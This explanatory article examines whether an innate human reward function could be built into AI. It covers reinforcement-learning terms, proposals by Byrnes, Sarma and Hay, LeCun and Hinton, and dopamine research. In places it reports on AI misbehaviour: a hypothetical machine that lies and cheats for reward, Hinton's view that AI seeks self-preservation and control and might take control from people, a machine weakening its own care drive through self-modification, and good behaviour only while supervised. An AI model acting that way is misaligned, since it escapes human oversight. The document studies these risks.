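# Whether humans have innate reward functions that could be transferred to robots

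## Reward, value and preference, and the argument for transferring them

An innate reward function is an inborn disposition to treat certain stimuli as good or bad for the purpose of learning. In humans, the standard example of a good stimulus is food, and that of a bad one is bodily injury. Some researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced AI systems from doing harm, hope to identify the reward function that drives human learning and build all or part of it into robots and other artificial agents. Most people grow up to care about at least some other people, and these researchers suspect that inborn drives are part of the reason. A machine that learned from the same drives might come to care about people too. The idea takes its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, and much of its evidence from neuroscience and psychology. Writers in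 these fields use "reward", "value" and "preference" in different senses, so the terms need defining first.

### Learning from a number

Reinforcement learning concerns an agent that acts in an environment step by step. At each step t the agent observes its situation, picks an action and receives a number, the reward rₜ. Nobody tells it which action was correct. It has to try actions and see what they bring, and its objective is to make the discounted sum of its rewards as large as possible:

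r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ. If gamma is 0, only the immediate reward counts, and the closer gamma is to 1, the more distant rewards count.

The reward function is the rule that assigns the numbers. The designers of a litter-collecting robot might give it +1 for each piece of litter, −10 if its battery dies away from the charger, and 0 otherwise. Such a rule is a very small part of a program, but it strongly affects what the program ends up doing. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games. It gets better and better at winning if it receives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and better and better at losing if the signs are swapped.

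A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its actions, such as "search the next room while the battery is more than half full, otherwise drive to the charger". An outside observer sees only the policy.

A value function is the agent's estimate of how much future reward a situation or plan will bring. Driving to the charger gives the robot a reward of 0, but it has a high value because a charged robot can go on collecting litter. The reward function supplies rewards directly, whereas the agent has to learn values from experience.

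One common method for doing so is temporal-difference learning, which corrects the estimate after every step. de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, explains it with a mouse that hears a sound and then gets cheese. Write V(s) for the value that the mouse attaches to a situation s, r for the reward that comes next, and s′ for the situation that follows. Leaving discounting aside, the error in the mouse's estimate is

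δ = [r + V(s′)] − V(s)

and the mouse adds this error to its old estimate. Say that the cheese yields a reward of 1 and that every value starts at 0. On the first occasion the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so the value of the sound rises to 1. On the second occasion the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and the mouse has nothing more to learn about the sound. (Practical algorithms add only a fraction of the error each time, so the estimate climbs gradually.) Now let a light come on just before the sound. No reward arrives between the two, but the error at the light is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, and the light gains value as well. A learned value can therefore teach in its turn.

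Reward and value can also conflict. Many people avoid a highly addictive drug because they do not want to become addicted. According to Byrnes in *Reward Function Design*, their reward function would score taking the drug as good, but their learned value function scores the plan of taking it as bad, and the value function determines what they do.

### One reward function, opposite choices

Two agents with the same reward function can choose differently if they discount future rewards at different rates. Suppose option A gives a reward of 4 now and option B gives a reward of 6 one step later. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 values B at 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 and chooses it over A. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 values B at only 3, so it chooses A. At a discount factor of two thirds, B is worth exactly 4 and the agent has no reason to favour either option.

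They differ in the planner, the process that turns a reward function into a policy. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *What AI Safety Researchers Have Written About the Nature of Human Values*, report the researcher Stuart Armstrong's notation, in which a person is a pair (p, R), where p is the planner, R is the reward function, and p(R) is the resulting policy. The planner need not be rational, and may include impatience, bad arithmetic or habit as well as careful calculation. Textbooks often count the discount factor as part of the problem the agent has to solve, but counting it as part of the planner is more convenient for comparing people with machines.

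A preference is either a disposition to choose one option over another or a judgment that favours one option over another. Butlin, in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, lists the two separately among the ways in which people treat things as valuable. People's choices can differ from their judgments, as in a test that Sotala (2016) describes in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*. A child points at either a tray with five treats or a tray with two, and then receives the other tray. Three-year-olds frequently point at the five, even though they understand the rule. Their choices imply that they prefer fewer treats, but they want more. The distinction matters because much work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, treats preferences as an adequate representation of human values. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*,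 describe that assumption as dominant and challenge it.

A utility function is a set of numbers that represents a preference ranking. If an agent prefers B to A, then B gets the higher number. The best-known version, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, starts from an agent who, faced with any two options, prefers one of them or is indifferent between them. The choice between A and B shows where each notion sits:

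| | Discount factor 0.9 | Discount factor 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function | A: 4, B: 6 | A: 4, B: 6 |
| Planner | discount by 0.9, take the larger | discount by 0.5, take the larger |
| Value now | A: 4, B: 5.4 | A: 4, B: 3 |
| Policy | take B | take A |
| Preference | B over A | A over B |
| Utility function | any numbers with B above A | any numbers with A above B |

Only the first row stays the same. Byrnes complains that writers often conflate the reward function with the agent's utility function or goals. *Reward is not the optimization target* likewise argues that reward is better understood as shaping an agent's cognition than as scoring outcomes.

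A utility function also leaves out the reasons for a preference. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, makes the point with a woman named Miriam who gets a flu shot. A utility function can record that Miriam values being vaccinated and that she values not having the flu. It cannot record that she values the first because of the second. To capture this, de Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome o as

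V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

where r(o) is what the outcome is worth to her in itself, and each impact term is the difference that she expects it to make to some other outcome xᵢ that she cares about. To put invented numbers on it, let a bout of flu count as −100 for Miriam and its absence as 0, and let her put her risk at 10 percent without the vaccine and 4 percent with it. Her expected loss shrinks from 10 to 4, so the impact is 6. If the jab itself is worth −1, being vaccinated has a value of 6 − 1 = 5. Miriam chooses it gladly, though the only thing it gives her directly is a sore arm. Someone who watched her and concluded that she finds injections rewarding would have got her reward function the wrong way round.

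### Inborn and learned value

If Miriam values her vaccination only because of the flu, and other things in her life only because of something else, then some things must matter to her in their own right. On the view behind the transfer proposal, these are stimuli that humans treat as good or bad from the outset. Butlin defines the human reward function as an innate disposition to treat stimuli this way, with food, sex and some social interactions as positive and injury and illness as negative. He excludes ice cream, books, sports and specific friendships because people have to learn to value them.

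The difference between food and ice cream follows from how the learning works. No child is born with an attitude to ice cream. When a child tastes some, the inborn response to food supplies a reward, and the value spreads to the ice cream itself, then to the tub in the freezer and perhaps to the chime of the ice cream van, much as it spread from the cheese to the sound. Similarly, company may be rewarding from birth, but nobody is born valuing a friendship with one particular classmate. Psychologists call stimuli that are rewarding from birth primary reinforcers, and those that gain value through what they predict, such as a $20 bill, secondary reinforcers.

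The definition needs the word "innate" because things a person has learned to value can also drive learning. Once the chime of the ice cream van has acquired value, it can pass value on to whatever comes before it, so without that word the definition would cover most of what a person has ever learned to like. The inborn reward function is much smaller than a person's values and does not determine them on its own. Two people with identical inborn dispositions, one raised near an ice cream van and one who has never tasted ice cream, will not want the same things on a hot afternoon.

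### The argument for transfer

Value learning means having an AI system learn what people value and act on it. People want this because a machine acts as its makers programmed it, and the program may be a poor match for what they intended. Soares warns of this problem in superintelligent machines in *The Value Learning Problem*. The system usually learns from people's feedback or behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning, for example, infers a reward function from what people do.

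However, people's behaviour shows only part of what they value. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in the bedroom, a value that most people hold but few have ever had occasion to show. The same is true of people's values about technologies that do not exist yet and catastrophes that have never happened. The more a machine can affect, the more such cases it has to get right, and nobody can list them all in advance.

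The human reward function looks like a way around this difficulty. If a person's many values grow out of a small inborn core, an engineer who had that core and a capable learning system would not need a list of the values. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) proposes inferring the reward functions that the human brain implements, screening them, and putting the relevant ones into AI systems, while leaving out those that would produce aggression, power-seeking or sycophancy. Byrnes gives a further reason for optimism, arguing that human social instincts seem to prove that some reward functions produce agents that are not ruthless, since humans are at least sometimes such agents.

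Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. Humans have a reward function. One rule assigns the numbers from which a person's brain learns.
2. It is inborn. Human biology settles which stimuli count as good or bad for learning, and upbringing and culture build on the result without changing it.
3. Researchers can find out what it is, by studying behaviour or the brain, in enough detail to write it as a program.
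4. It is worth copying. The function, or the part of it that survives screening, steers people towards values that one would want in a powerful machine.
5. Installing it yields the intended values. A machine that learns from this reward function comes to hold the values that the function gives people.

Premise 5 implicitly requires that the machine's planner and experiences will resemble a person's closely enough, or that the differences will not matter. The choice between A and B showed that agents with the same reward function can still choose differently, and the ice cream van example showed how much depends on what a learner happens to encounter.

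If all five premises held, specifying human values would become a problem of measurement. Engineers would have to find one function, copy it correctly and let the machine learn, without first settling what human values are, which philosophers have not agreed on. The machine would pick up particular attachments and local customs from the people around it, as a child does. It would judge new things by what it had come to care about, even where its designers had written no rule, and those concerns would have the same origin as ours. They would not need to write a separate rule for the scorpion, because a machine that cared about people's safety and knew what scorpions do could work out how to respond to one.

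The argument needs each premise. Engineers could not use a single inborn reward function that nobody could identify, and one that researchers had fully mapped could still be a bad thing to give a machine. Some advocates defend a weaker version. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Adam Marblestone, who worked on neuroscience at Google DeepMind and now runs the research organisation Convergent Research, argues for emulating the way the brain teaches itself, without copying the brain exactly. Byrnes hopes that an account of how inborn drives lead to compassion could be a starting point for designing new reward functions. These versions weaken premises 1 and 3 to the claim that humans have some social drives (the inborn rewards and aversions that bear on other people) and that researchers can work out how those drives operate. They weaken premise 5 much less, since even a reward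 function that only borrows from the human one has to produce, in a machine, the concern for others that its designers wanted.

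## Proposals to give machines human or animal drives

Researchers who want to give machines human or animal drives disagree about how much to copy. Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay would start from seven emotional systems that all mammals share. Yann LeCun would choose the objectives himself and copy only the way evolution hardwires them. Geoffrey Hinton wants just the instinct that makes mothers care for their babies. All of them point to something that already works in nature, and Byrnes has explained what one can infer from that.

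### The existence-proof argument

Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, imagines that programmers have built a machine that learns much as the human brain does. It is powerful, but it pursues its reward with no concern for people and will lie and cheat to get it. Its source code has a slot for the reward function, and the programmers can put whatever they want there. Byrnes regards the question of what to put there as unsolved, but he thinks that a good answer probably exists. His reasoning has four steps:

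1. Some people come to care about others. They are compassionate and helpful, and they follow norms.
2. These motives grow out of inborn drives, which serve as the brain's reward function.
3. So at least one reward function can produce such motives, in at least one kind of learner.
4. A machine that learned in a sufficiently human-like way could therefore probably acquire them too, given a suitable reward function.

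This is an existence proof: it shows from one case that such cases are possible, but not how to make another. If human kindness does grow out of inborn drives, then humans are a counterexample to the claim that every agent that learns from reward ends up ruthless.

Byrnes also argues that little is lost by assuming that people can bring about a good future. If they can, sufficiently human-like machines probably can too, and if they can't, we are in trouble whatever anyone builds. This seems right as far as it goes, but if people do achieve a good future, billions of them will have worked on it over generations, checking and correcting each other. One machine with the same motives and far more power might not do as well.

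The argument also leaves a gap between people and machines, which is easier to see in symbols. As before, let R be a reward function and p a planner, and let E be everything that the learner experiences. Write C(R, p, E) for the claim that such a learner comes to care about others. Human beings show that

C(R, p, E) is true for some human R, p and E.

Engineers need something else:

C(R′, p′, E′) is true for a machine's planner p′, a machine's experiences E′, and some reward function R′ that they can find.

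As with premise 5, p′ and E′ have to be similar enough to the human originals, unless a different reward function can make up for the differences. Nobody knows how similar they must be. Byrnes accepts this, and warns against copying human instincts "slavishly". People have always had those instincts together with a human body, culture and pace of life, and he does not assume that the same drives would produce the same behaviour without them.

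Human drives produce mixed results even in people. Byrnes would rather not have machines with teenage angst, bloodlust or a craving for status, so he would keep the drives behind sympathy and the wish for approval and drop those that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering. He also worries that people may behave well partly because they might get caught if they misbehaved. In a debate he stages with himself on this point, the optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. One politician is weak evidence, and other people always had more power to check Lee than they might have over a superintelligent machine.

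The argument gives a reason to look for a suitable reward function, but it does not identify one or show that one will be found in time.

### Seven emotional systems

A machine that learns human values by watching people has to start with a guess about them, and if the guess is bad, the machine can do damage before it has seen enough to correct it. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, give the example of a domestic robot that works out that the family pet is nutritious but not that the family loves it. They propose to take the initial guess from affective neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces emotion.

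They argue that human values consist, roughly, of mammalian values, human cognition and several millennia of social and cultural evolution. For the mammalian part, they rely on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and his co-author Lucy Biven, who distinguish seven motivational and emotional systems. Panksepp and Biven place the core circuits mainly in subcortical regions, which lie beneath the neocortex and vary less between species.

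| System | What it does | Brain areas involved |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking | Prompts exploration, such as a mother's search for food, and enables the other systems | Dopamine system, especially around the ventral tegmental area and nucleus accumbens |
| Rage | Drives an animal against a specific threat | Medial amygdala, medial hypothalamus, periaqueductal grey |
| Fear | Puts an animal in a state that it wants to escape; it usually freezes first and may flee later | Central amygdala, anterior and medial hypothalamus, dorsal periaqueductal grey |
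| Lust | Leads to courtship and reproduction | Anterior and ventromedial hypothalamus |
| Care | Produces tenderness towards loved ones, above all offspring | Ventromedial hypothalamus, oxytocin system |
| Panic/grief | Causes psychological pain, for example when a young animal loses its caregiver, and so drives animals to seek company | Periaqueductal grey, ventral septal area, anterior cingulate |
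| Play | Helps young animals to form bonds and practise skills | Midline thalamus, though researchers have located it less precisely |

Sarma and Hay would specify only the mammalian values in advance. The machine's own cognition would take the place of human cognition. It would learn culture from literature, films and the internet, much as a child learns the customs around food without living through the history that produced them.

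A good initial guess reduces the number of observations a robot needs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot must be 99 percent sure (odds of 99 to 1) whether the family sees its cat as a companion or as livestock, and that the odds of "companion" triple each time it sees someone stroke the cat. A robot that starts with even odds needs five observations, because 3⁴ = 81 is too low and 3⁵ = 243 is enough. A robot that knows about the care system might start at 19 to 1 and need only two, because 19 × 3² = 171.

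However, a wrong initial guess slows the robot's learning. Suppose the animal is a hen on a farm, and each observation triples the odds of "livestock". The robot that starts with even odds again needs five observations to reach 99 to 1, but the one that starts at 19 to 1 for "companion" needs seven, because its odds must change by a factor of 19 × 99 = 1,881 and 3⁶ is only 729. Sarma and Hay note that the line between pets and food can blur on a farm.

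They also hope that a common mammalian core will make human disagreements easier to settle. If one friend wants Indian food and the other wants Italian, perhaps the first simply likes spice and the second wants noodles, so a Thai restaurant would suit both. Cultures in conflict may likewise have compatible values that a more intelligent machine could detect. But shared drives can also cause conflict, as when two stags fight because they want the same thing.

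It is less clear what the machine would do with the seven systems. It could use them as information about people, so that a robot that knows separation is painful would avoid parting a child from its parents. Or they could be the robot's own drives, so that separation would be painful for the robot. Sarma and Hay suggest both uses, writing of initial assumptions about the values that the machine is trying to learn and also of a machine built around "a core mammalian goal structure". The two uses differ most for rage. A robot that understands rage can avoid provoking people, but few customers would want a robot that becomes enraged itself. Using the list only as information would fit the approach of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose machines would learn what people want and have no drives of their own.

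The case for installing drives is stronger if the machine is neuromorphic, meaning that it imitates the computations of the brain. Assuming that a machine will behave like a person is normally a mistake, which Sarma and Hay call anthropomorphic bias. They distinguish it from anthropomorphic design, which is deliberately building a machine that shares important features with the human mind. In 2017, researchers interested in neuromorphic machines argued that reasoning from the human case is appropriate, and even crucial, for such machines. They suggested that basic drives to interact with others might be essential to a machine's cognitive development and might also make it friendly.

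If social drives help machines learn, developers would have a selfish reason to include them. A child who wants company spends a lot of time around people who talk to it and show it things, and a machine without that desire might learn less. But wanting company is different from caring about others, and plenty of sociable people are selfish, so the drives that help a machine learn from people may not make it kind.

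### Hardwired objectives

LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, described his own proposal as the machine equivalent of instincts. According to Futurism, he had already written on Twitter that evolution gave humans "hardwired drives for dominance or submission" and that AI assistants would have hardwired drives too. He did not see why people should feel threatened by leading machines smarter than themselves, since politicians and executives often lead people who are smarter than they are.

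Yann LeCun calls his design objective-driven AI. According to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun*, he would hardwire the system's architecture so that it can act only to complete the objectives people give it, subject to guardrails. The two most important guardrails are submission to humans and empathy. The Decoder lists some of his simpler guardrails, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm when people are nearby, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

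In symbols, the system would choose the action a that

minimises C(a), subject to gᵢ(a) ≤ 0 for every guardrail i,

where C(a) is the cost of the action for the task in hand and gᵢ(a) is above zero if the action violates guardrail i. Suppose that a kitchen robot can hand over a knife in two seconds by swinging it past the cook, or in five seconds by going round. If C is the time taken, the robot would prefer the swing, but a guardrail rules it out, so the robot goes round.

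LeCun's guardrails differ from an inborn reward function because they would apply at the moment of choice, whatever the system had learned. Reward affects what an agent does only through what the agent learns, and learned values can end up opposing it, as in the case of the addictive drug. Unlike people, who can override their instincts, his machines could not override their guardrails. LeCun borrows the idea that some objectives are built in, but not the way drives work in people or most of what those drives aim at.

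If the guardrails worked, engineers would not have to hope that a good reward function leads to good values, but they would have to write the guardrails. A test for empathy is harder to write than one that compares the position of a robot's arm with the position of the cook, because it has to infer from camera images and words how a person feels and what would help, which no sensor measures directly.

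### Maternal instincts

LeCun was replying to Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for discoveries behind modern neural networks. *The 'Godfather of AI' Says Artificial Intelligence Needs Programming With 'Maternal Instincts'* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Hinton made his proposal in a keynote speech at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. Hinton expects machines to become much more intelligent than people, and wants them to care deeply about people when they do.

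Hinton thinks that any smart AI system that acts on its own will soon develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control, so people should not rely on dominating it (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He thinks they need an example of a less intelligent being that controls a more intelligent one, and the only one he knows of is a baby and its mother.

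The example depends on the mother's drives. A baby's crying distresses its mother and its smile pleases her, so she gets up at night to care for it, even though it cannot threaten her or reason with her. In the language of reinforcement learning, the baby's welfare, or at least the signs of it, affects her reward. Hinton wants machines to relate to people as the mother relates to her baby. He has described this instinct but has not supplied a reward function that would produce it.

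Marie Boran's April 2026 column for TechCentral.ie notes that he repeated the idea on Canadian radio in February, and quotes his case for AI mothers over AI assistants: "you can't fire your mother". He made the proposal again around the time of a summit in New York in late May, and TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026) reports that cognitive scientists then argued over whether AI is a new kind of being or a tool for prediction. Ma's *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (2026) reports that he told *The Atlantic* in September that a more intelligent system might be safer if its main concern were human well-being, but that present systems are mainly concerned with whatever goal they have been given.

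Hinton presented the idea on 20 October 2026 at Starmus, a science festival in Tenerife. *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), a story by the Spanish news agency EFE published in ABC Color, describes the proposed machine as something like a mother programmed to look after a helpless baby. According to Magdaleno's *KI als Mutter* (2026), Hinton thinks it more than likely that machines will far outdo people at practically every intellectual task within the next decade.

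LeCun called Hinton's proposal a simplified version of his own, but the two conflict on the central point of whether the machine submits to people. LeCun's does, while Hinton's would act like a mother, who decides what her baby eats and when it sleeps, and ignores many of its wishes for its own good. Hinton seems to accept this, since he told *The Atlantic* that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control away from people because that is how to get things done. A machine could therefore have the maternal instinct he asks for and still leave adults with little say in their own lives.

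### Objections to the maternal model

Some critics, including Dupré in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, question whether humans have a maternal instinct to copy. There is strong evidence that maternal behavior in other mammals has an inborn basis. Hormones such as oxytocin and prolactin act on brain systems that make a mother nurture and protect her young. Emotion Researcher's *Brain Circuits for Parental Behavior and Love* reports that damage to certain core regions makes rats and sheep lose interest in their young.

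But a mother rat is attracted to pups in general, while a ewe becomes attracted to one particular lamb, so an engineer would have to choose which instinct to copy. A machine modelled on the rat might look after anyone who seemed human to it. One modelled on the ewe might be devoted to its owner and indifferent to other people, which is worrying in a very powerful machine.

Human mothers' care for their children also depends on social pressure and support, as well as instinct. Relatives and neighbours may disapprove of a mother who neglects her child, and a court may remove the child from her custody. Mothers also get help. National Geographic (2018) reports that the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes, who spent time with Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania in the 1980s and 1990s, was struck by how much the older women contributed economically. Nobody could remove humans from the care of a superintelligent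 machine, so Hinton's machine would have to rely on the maternal drive alone. Human mothers are therefore poor evidence that the drive would be strong enough, though this does not show that it would be too weak.

Boran also calls the metaphor sexist because it assumes that care is feminine. That is a fair complaint about the wording, but it doesn't undermine the engineering idea. In species where fathers help raise the young, similar brain systems influence their care, so Hinton could just as well speak of parental instincts.

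The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that maternal instincts in humans depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack, according to TechCentral.ie's summary of his argument. A machine could at best simulate caring, which would not guarantee how the machine will behave once its incentives change.

If real care requires a body with hormones, no program has it, however well it behaves. Hinton would probably disagree, as he believes that AI already has subjective experience comparable to that of humans, a view that many scientists reject according to Fabbretti (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, uno de los padres de la IA*. Safety, however, depends on what the machine does, whether or not it feels anything. Oxytocin works partly by making certain stimuli more rewarding, and a program can assign high reward to a stimulus without any oxytocin. Whether that captures enough of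 what hormones do for a mother is an open question, which Thagard's argument does not settle.

His point about incentives is harder to answer. A nurse who cares about patients and one who only wants to keep the job may behave identically until the supervisor leaves. The same goes for a machine that values people's welfare in itself and one that has learned that kindness earns reward. The problem arises because a reward is different from what an agent learns to value, so it would affect even a perfect silicon copy of the maternal drive. A lack of hormones does not explain it, since both nurses have them.

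In 2025 Hinton argued that most superintelligent AI mothers would not want to remove their maternal instinct, because they would not want humans to die. But EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026), citing EFE, reports that at Starmus he raised a further doubt about his own proposal, questioning whether developers could give a machine a protective disposition that would last even if the machine could modify its own code.

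His 2025 argument has some force. A loving mother would refuse a pill that would make her stop caring about her child, because she judges the offer by what she cares about now and can see what would happen to the child. A machine that truly cared about people would have the same reason not to change the code that makes it care. However, an exhausted mother might well accept earplugs, which would block out the crying without changing what she wants for the child. A machine whose drive worked through a distress signal could turn the signal down and still believe that it cared.

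A machine that rewrites its own code could also damage the drive by accident. Suppose, for illustration, that each rewrite has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking the drive and that nothing ever repairs it. After 1,000 rewrites, the chance that the drive is still intact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. The real risk could be far lower, since a machine that cared about people would presumably check its work. But it would have to know which parts of its code made it care and check each rewrite before it took effect, because a machine that had already lost the drive would have no reason to restore it.

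## Whether the human brain has one reward function

The first premise is that humans have a single reward function. Butlin is not sure that they do. In reinforcement learning theory, he notes, a reward function defines optimal behaviour as whatever brings the most reward, and it also describes the feedback that an agent receives. He applies only the second role to humans. In his account, a person's reward function is therefore a fact about how that person's brain learns, and people have one only if they "engage in reinforcement learning".

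He thinks the premise could fail in two ways. The brain may contain several learning systems that use different reward functions, so no single function is the person's. Or reinforcement learning may be a poor model of how people learn and choose, and then there may be no reward function to find.

### Dopamine and the prediction error

The best evidence that brains learn from something like reward comes from dopamine neurons, cells in the midbrain that release dopamine in regions involved in motivation and choice. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared recordings from these cells in monkeys with the error in temporal-difference learning. With discounting, the formula for that error becomes

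δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

In one task, a monkey received fruit juice for touching a lever after a light came on. Early in training, most of the dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days, they fired the burst just after the light came on, and no longer after the juice arrived. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing fell well below its resting rate at the moment the juice should have come.

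The formula gives the same pattern. Let the juice be worth 1 and, for simplicity, let γ be 1:

| Event | r(t) | V(t+1) | V(t) | Error | Dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice before training | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Burst |
| Light after training | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Burst |
| Juice after training | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No change |
| No juice after training | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Dip |

The neurons also behaved much alike. Between 55 and 80 percent of them showed each response, and they fired in the same way for a piece of apple as for juice. A puff of air on the hand or a drop of salt water in the mouth did not produce the burst. A single signal that is the same for apple and juice and reaches many parts of the brain at once is roughly what one would expect if a single rule assigned the numbers.

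Later experiments tested whether the dopamine signal causes learning. A rat that has learned that a light predicts food learns nothing about a sound later paired with the light, because the food is no longer a surprise. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes a 2013 experiment in which Steinberg and colleagues artificially activated rats' dopamine neurons to supply the missing prediction error. The rats then learned about the new cue.

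*Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) reports that Naoshige Uchida's group at Harvard has more recently traced part of the circuit that computes the error. When the researchers stimulated a certain type of neuron in the striatum, a region below the cortex, the dopamine neurons fired a burst and then went quiet. The inhibition arrives slightly after the excitation, so the cells in effect subtract what has just happened from what is happening now. The circuit worked this way even in untrained mice, so at least this part of the learning machinery seems to be in place before the animal learns anything.

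But none of these experiments explains where r(t), the reward term in the formula, comes from. Schultz and colleagues assumed that the dopamine neurons had access to it. Uchida's group bypassed it by letting mice smell an odour and then stimulating their dopamine fibres directly instead of giving them water. Nathaniel Daw, a Princeton neuroscientist who admired the study, told Mesa that it is still unclear how the brain determines a reward's value. The dopamine work strongly supports the existence of a teaching signal, but it is much weaker evidence that a single rule lies behind that signal.

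### A common scale of value

If one rule scores food, money and company, some part of the brain might represent the value of all three on one scale. Neuroeconomists, who study the neural basis of choice, call such a scale a common currency, and researchers have found candidate regions for it. Daw's *Multiple decision making systems in the brain* lists studies in which attractive faces, a favourite cola, expected money and the smell of food all activated the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex or the striatum. Juechems and Summerfield's *Where does value come from?* (2019) reports that single cells in the orbitofrontal cortex respond to the value of a drink on offer, regardless of its taste.

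Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that the brain normally uses a single reward function. By "value" they mean the worth of a single item or event, which is r in the formula, not V, so their objection applies directly to the first premise. In the study that first found value-related neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, the cells responded weakly to option B when the alternative was better and strongly when it was worse. If the cells had encoded value on a common scale, their response to B would have been the same in both cases. They may instead have been registering which option the monkey preferred. Most cells in the area show no relationship to value.

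Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If the cells encode amounts on a common scale, two offers of 0.05 millilitres of juice, presented together for the first time, should produce about the same activity as one offer of 0.10 millilitres. As of 2021, they knew of nobody who had run this test.

Some researchers suggest that brains often learn a policy directly. Suppose that four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A learner that only adjusts its tendency to take each action may end up with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It always gets the most juice available, but nobody could work out from those four numbers that the second action brings twice as much juice as the first.

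In an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues, people learned which of two options won them money more often, and which of two others lost them money less often. When they then had to choose between the worse option from the winning pair and the better option from the losing pair, they tended to choose the one from the losing pair. This fits the idea that they had learned only to pick one option over its partner, since people who had stored what each option was worth would not choose that way.

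This is a good argument against a stored list of values, but a weaker one against a reward function. The policy learner still needs a signal that three drops are better than two. The drops provide that signal in the juice example, and the gains and losses provide it in the experiment. Hayden and Niv accept that models which add up different kinds of reward presuppose some common currency, though it need not be as consistent as economists expect. A person could have one reward function without storing the values it has assigned.

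### Several learning systems

Butlin's first doubt rests on a review by Daw and O'Doherty (2013), *Multiple Systems for Value Learning*, which distinguishes three systems that influence decisions. The Pavlovian system attaches responses such as salivation or approach to whatever predicts an outcome. The habitual system repeats actions that have been rewarded before. The goal-directed system chooses an action based on its expected outcome. O'Doherty, Cockburn and Pauli also find, in *Learning, Reward, and Decision Making*, that these systems depend on at least partly separate sets of neurons.

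The usual way to tell habits from goal-directed actions is to make the outcome less attractive. For example, an experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food pellets, then lets it eat pellets until it wants no more. If the rat stops pressing at once, it was pressing to get the pellets, whereas if it continues, it was pressing out of habit. When food takes two actions to obtain, animals that no longer want the food sometimes perform the first action but omit the second, which suggests that the habitual and goal-directed systems may value the same food differently.

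However, a brain with several learning systems could still have only one reward function. The habit may persist because the rat stored a value for the lever last week and has not updated it since. Both systems could have learned from the same reward and differ only in how they use it. Refuting the first premise would require finding two systems that assign different rewards to the same event at the same moment, for a reason other than one of them being out of date. Butlin says only that if the systems use different reward functions, people lack a unique one.

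One imaging study suggests that the division is less sharp than expected. Pool, Pauli and colleagues, in *Neural substrates of parallel devaluation-sensitive and devaluation-insensitive Pavlovian learning in humans*, looked for brain regions that track an outcome's current value and regions that do not. Areas whose activity follows reward prediction errors appeared to track current value, although theory predicted that they would not. This would make more sense if the reward signal itself depended on how much a person currently wants the outcome.

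### Newer readings of dopamine

Other researchers question whether dopamine carries a reward prediction error at all. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) found that an hour with many pairings of a cue and a reward does not teach more than an hour with few. This contradicts the standard account, in which every pairing is a chance to learn. They gave thirsty mice a drop of sugar water after a short tone. One group heard the tone 50 times a day, about once a minute, and the other heard it 6 times a day, about once every ten minutes.

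The first group needed 94 pairings on average before its licking showed that it had learned what the tone meant, and the second group needed 8.8. Dopamine responses to the tone appeared after 36 pairings in the first group and 3.6 in the second. Both groups therefore took about the same total time to learn, although the second had about a tenth as many pairings in that time. Burke and colleagues found the same kind of scaling when they used electric shocks instead of sugar water.

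They explain this with a model in which an animal learns by looking back from an important event to the cues that preceded it, and learns more from rarer events. Vijay Namboodiri, the study's senior researcher, has proposed that dopamine signals whether a meaningful event has a recent cause.

Defenders of the standard account have replied with their own experiments. The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* describes one that used virtual reality to teleport mice along a track. A jump towards the reward suddenly raises V(t+1) − V(t), and a jump away lowers it. Dopamine briefly rose or fell accordingly. *Dopamine and learning* (Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes, 2025) reports that another new study confirms that dopamine drives learning through a prediction error.

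The first premise hardly depends on which side of this argument is right. An animal that learns by looking back from an event to what preceded it still needs a way to distinguish sugar water, which is worth looking back from, from the click of a door, which is not. An innate reward function would provide that distinction. The argument matters more for the fifth premise, because a machine could also differ from a person in its learning rule.

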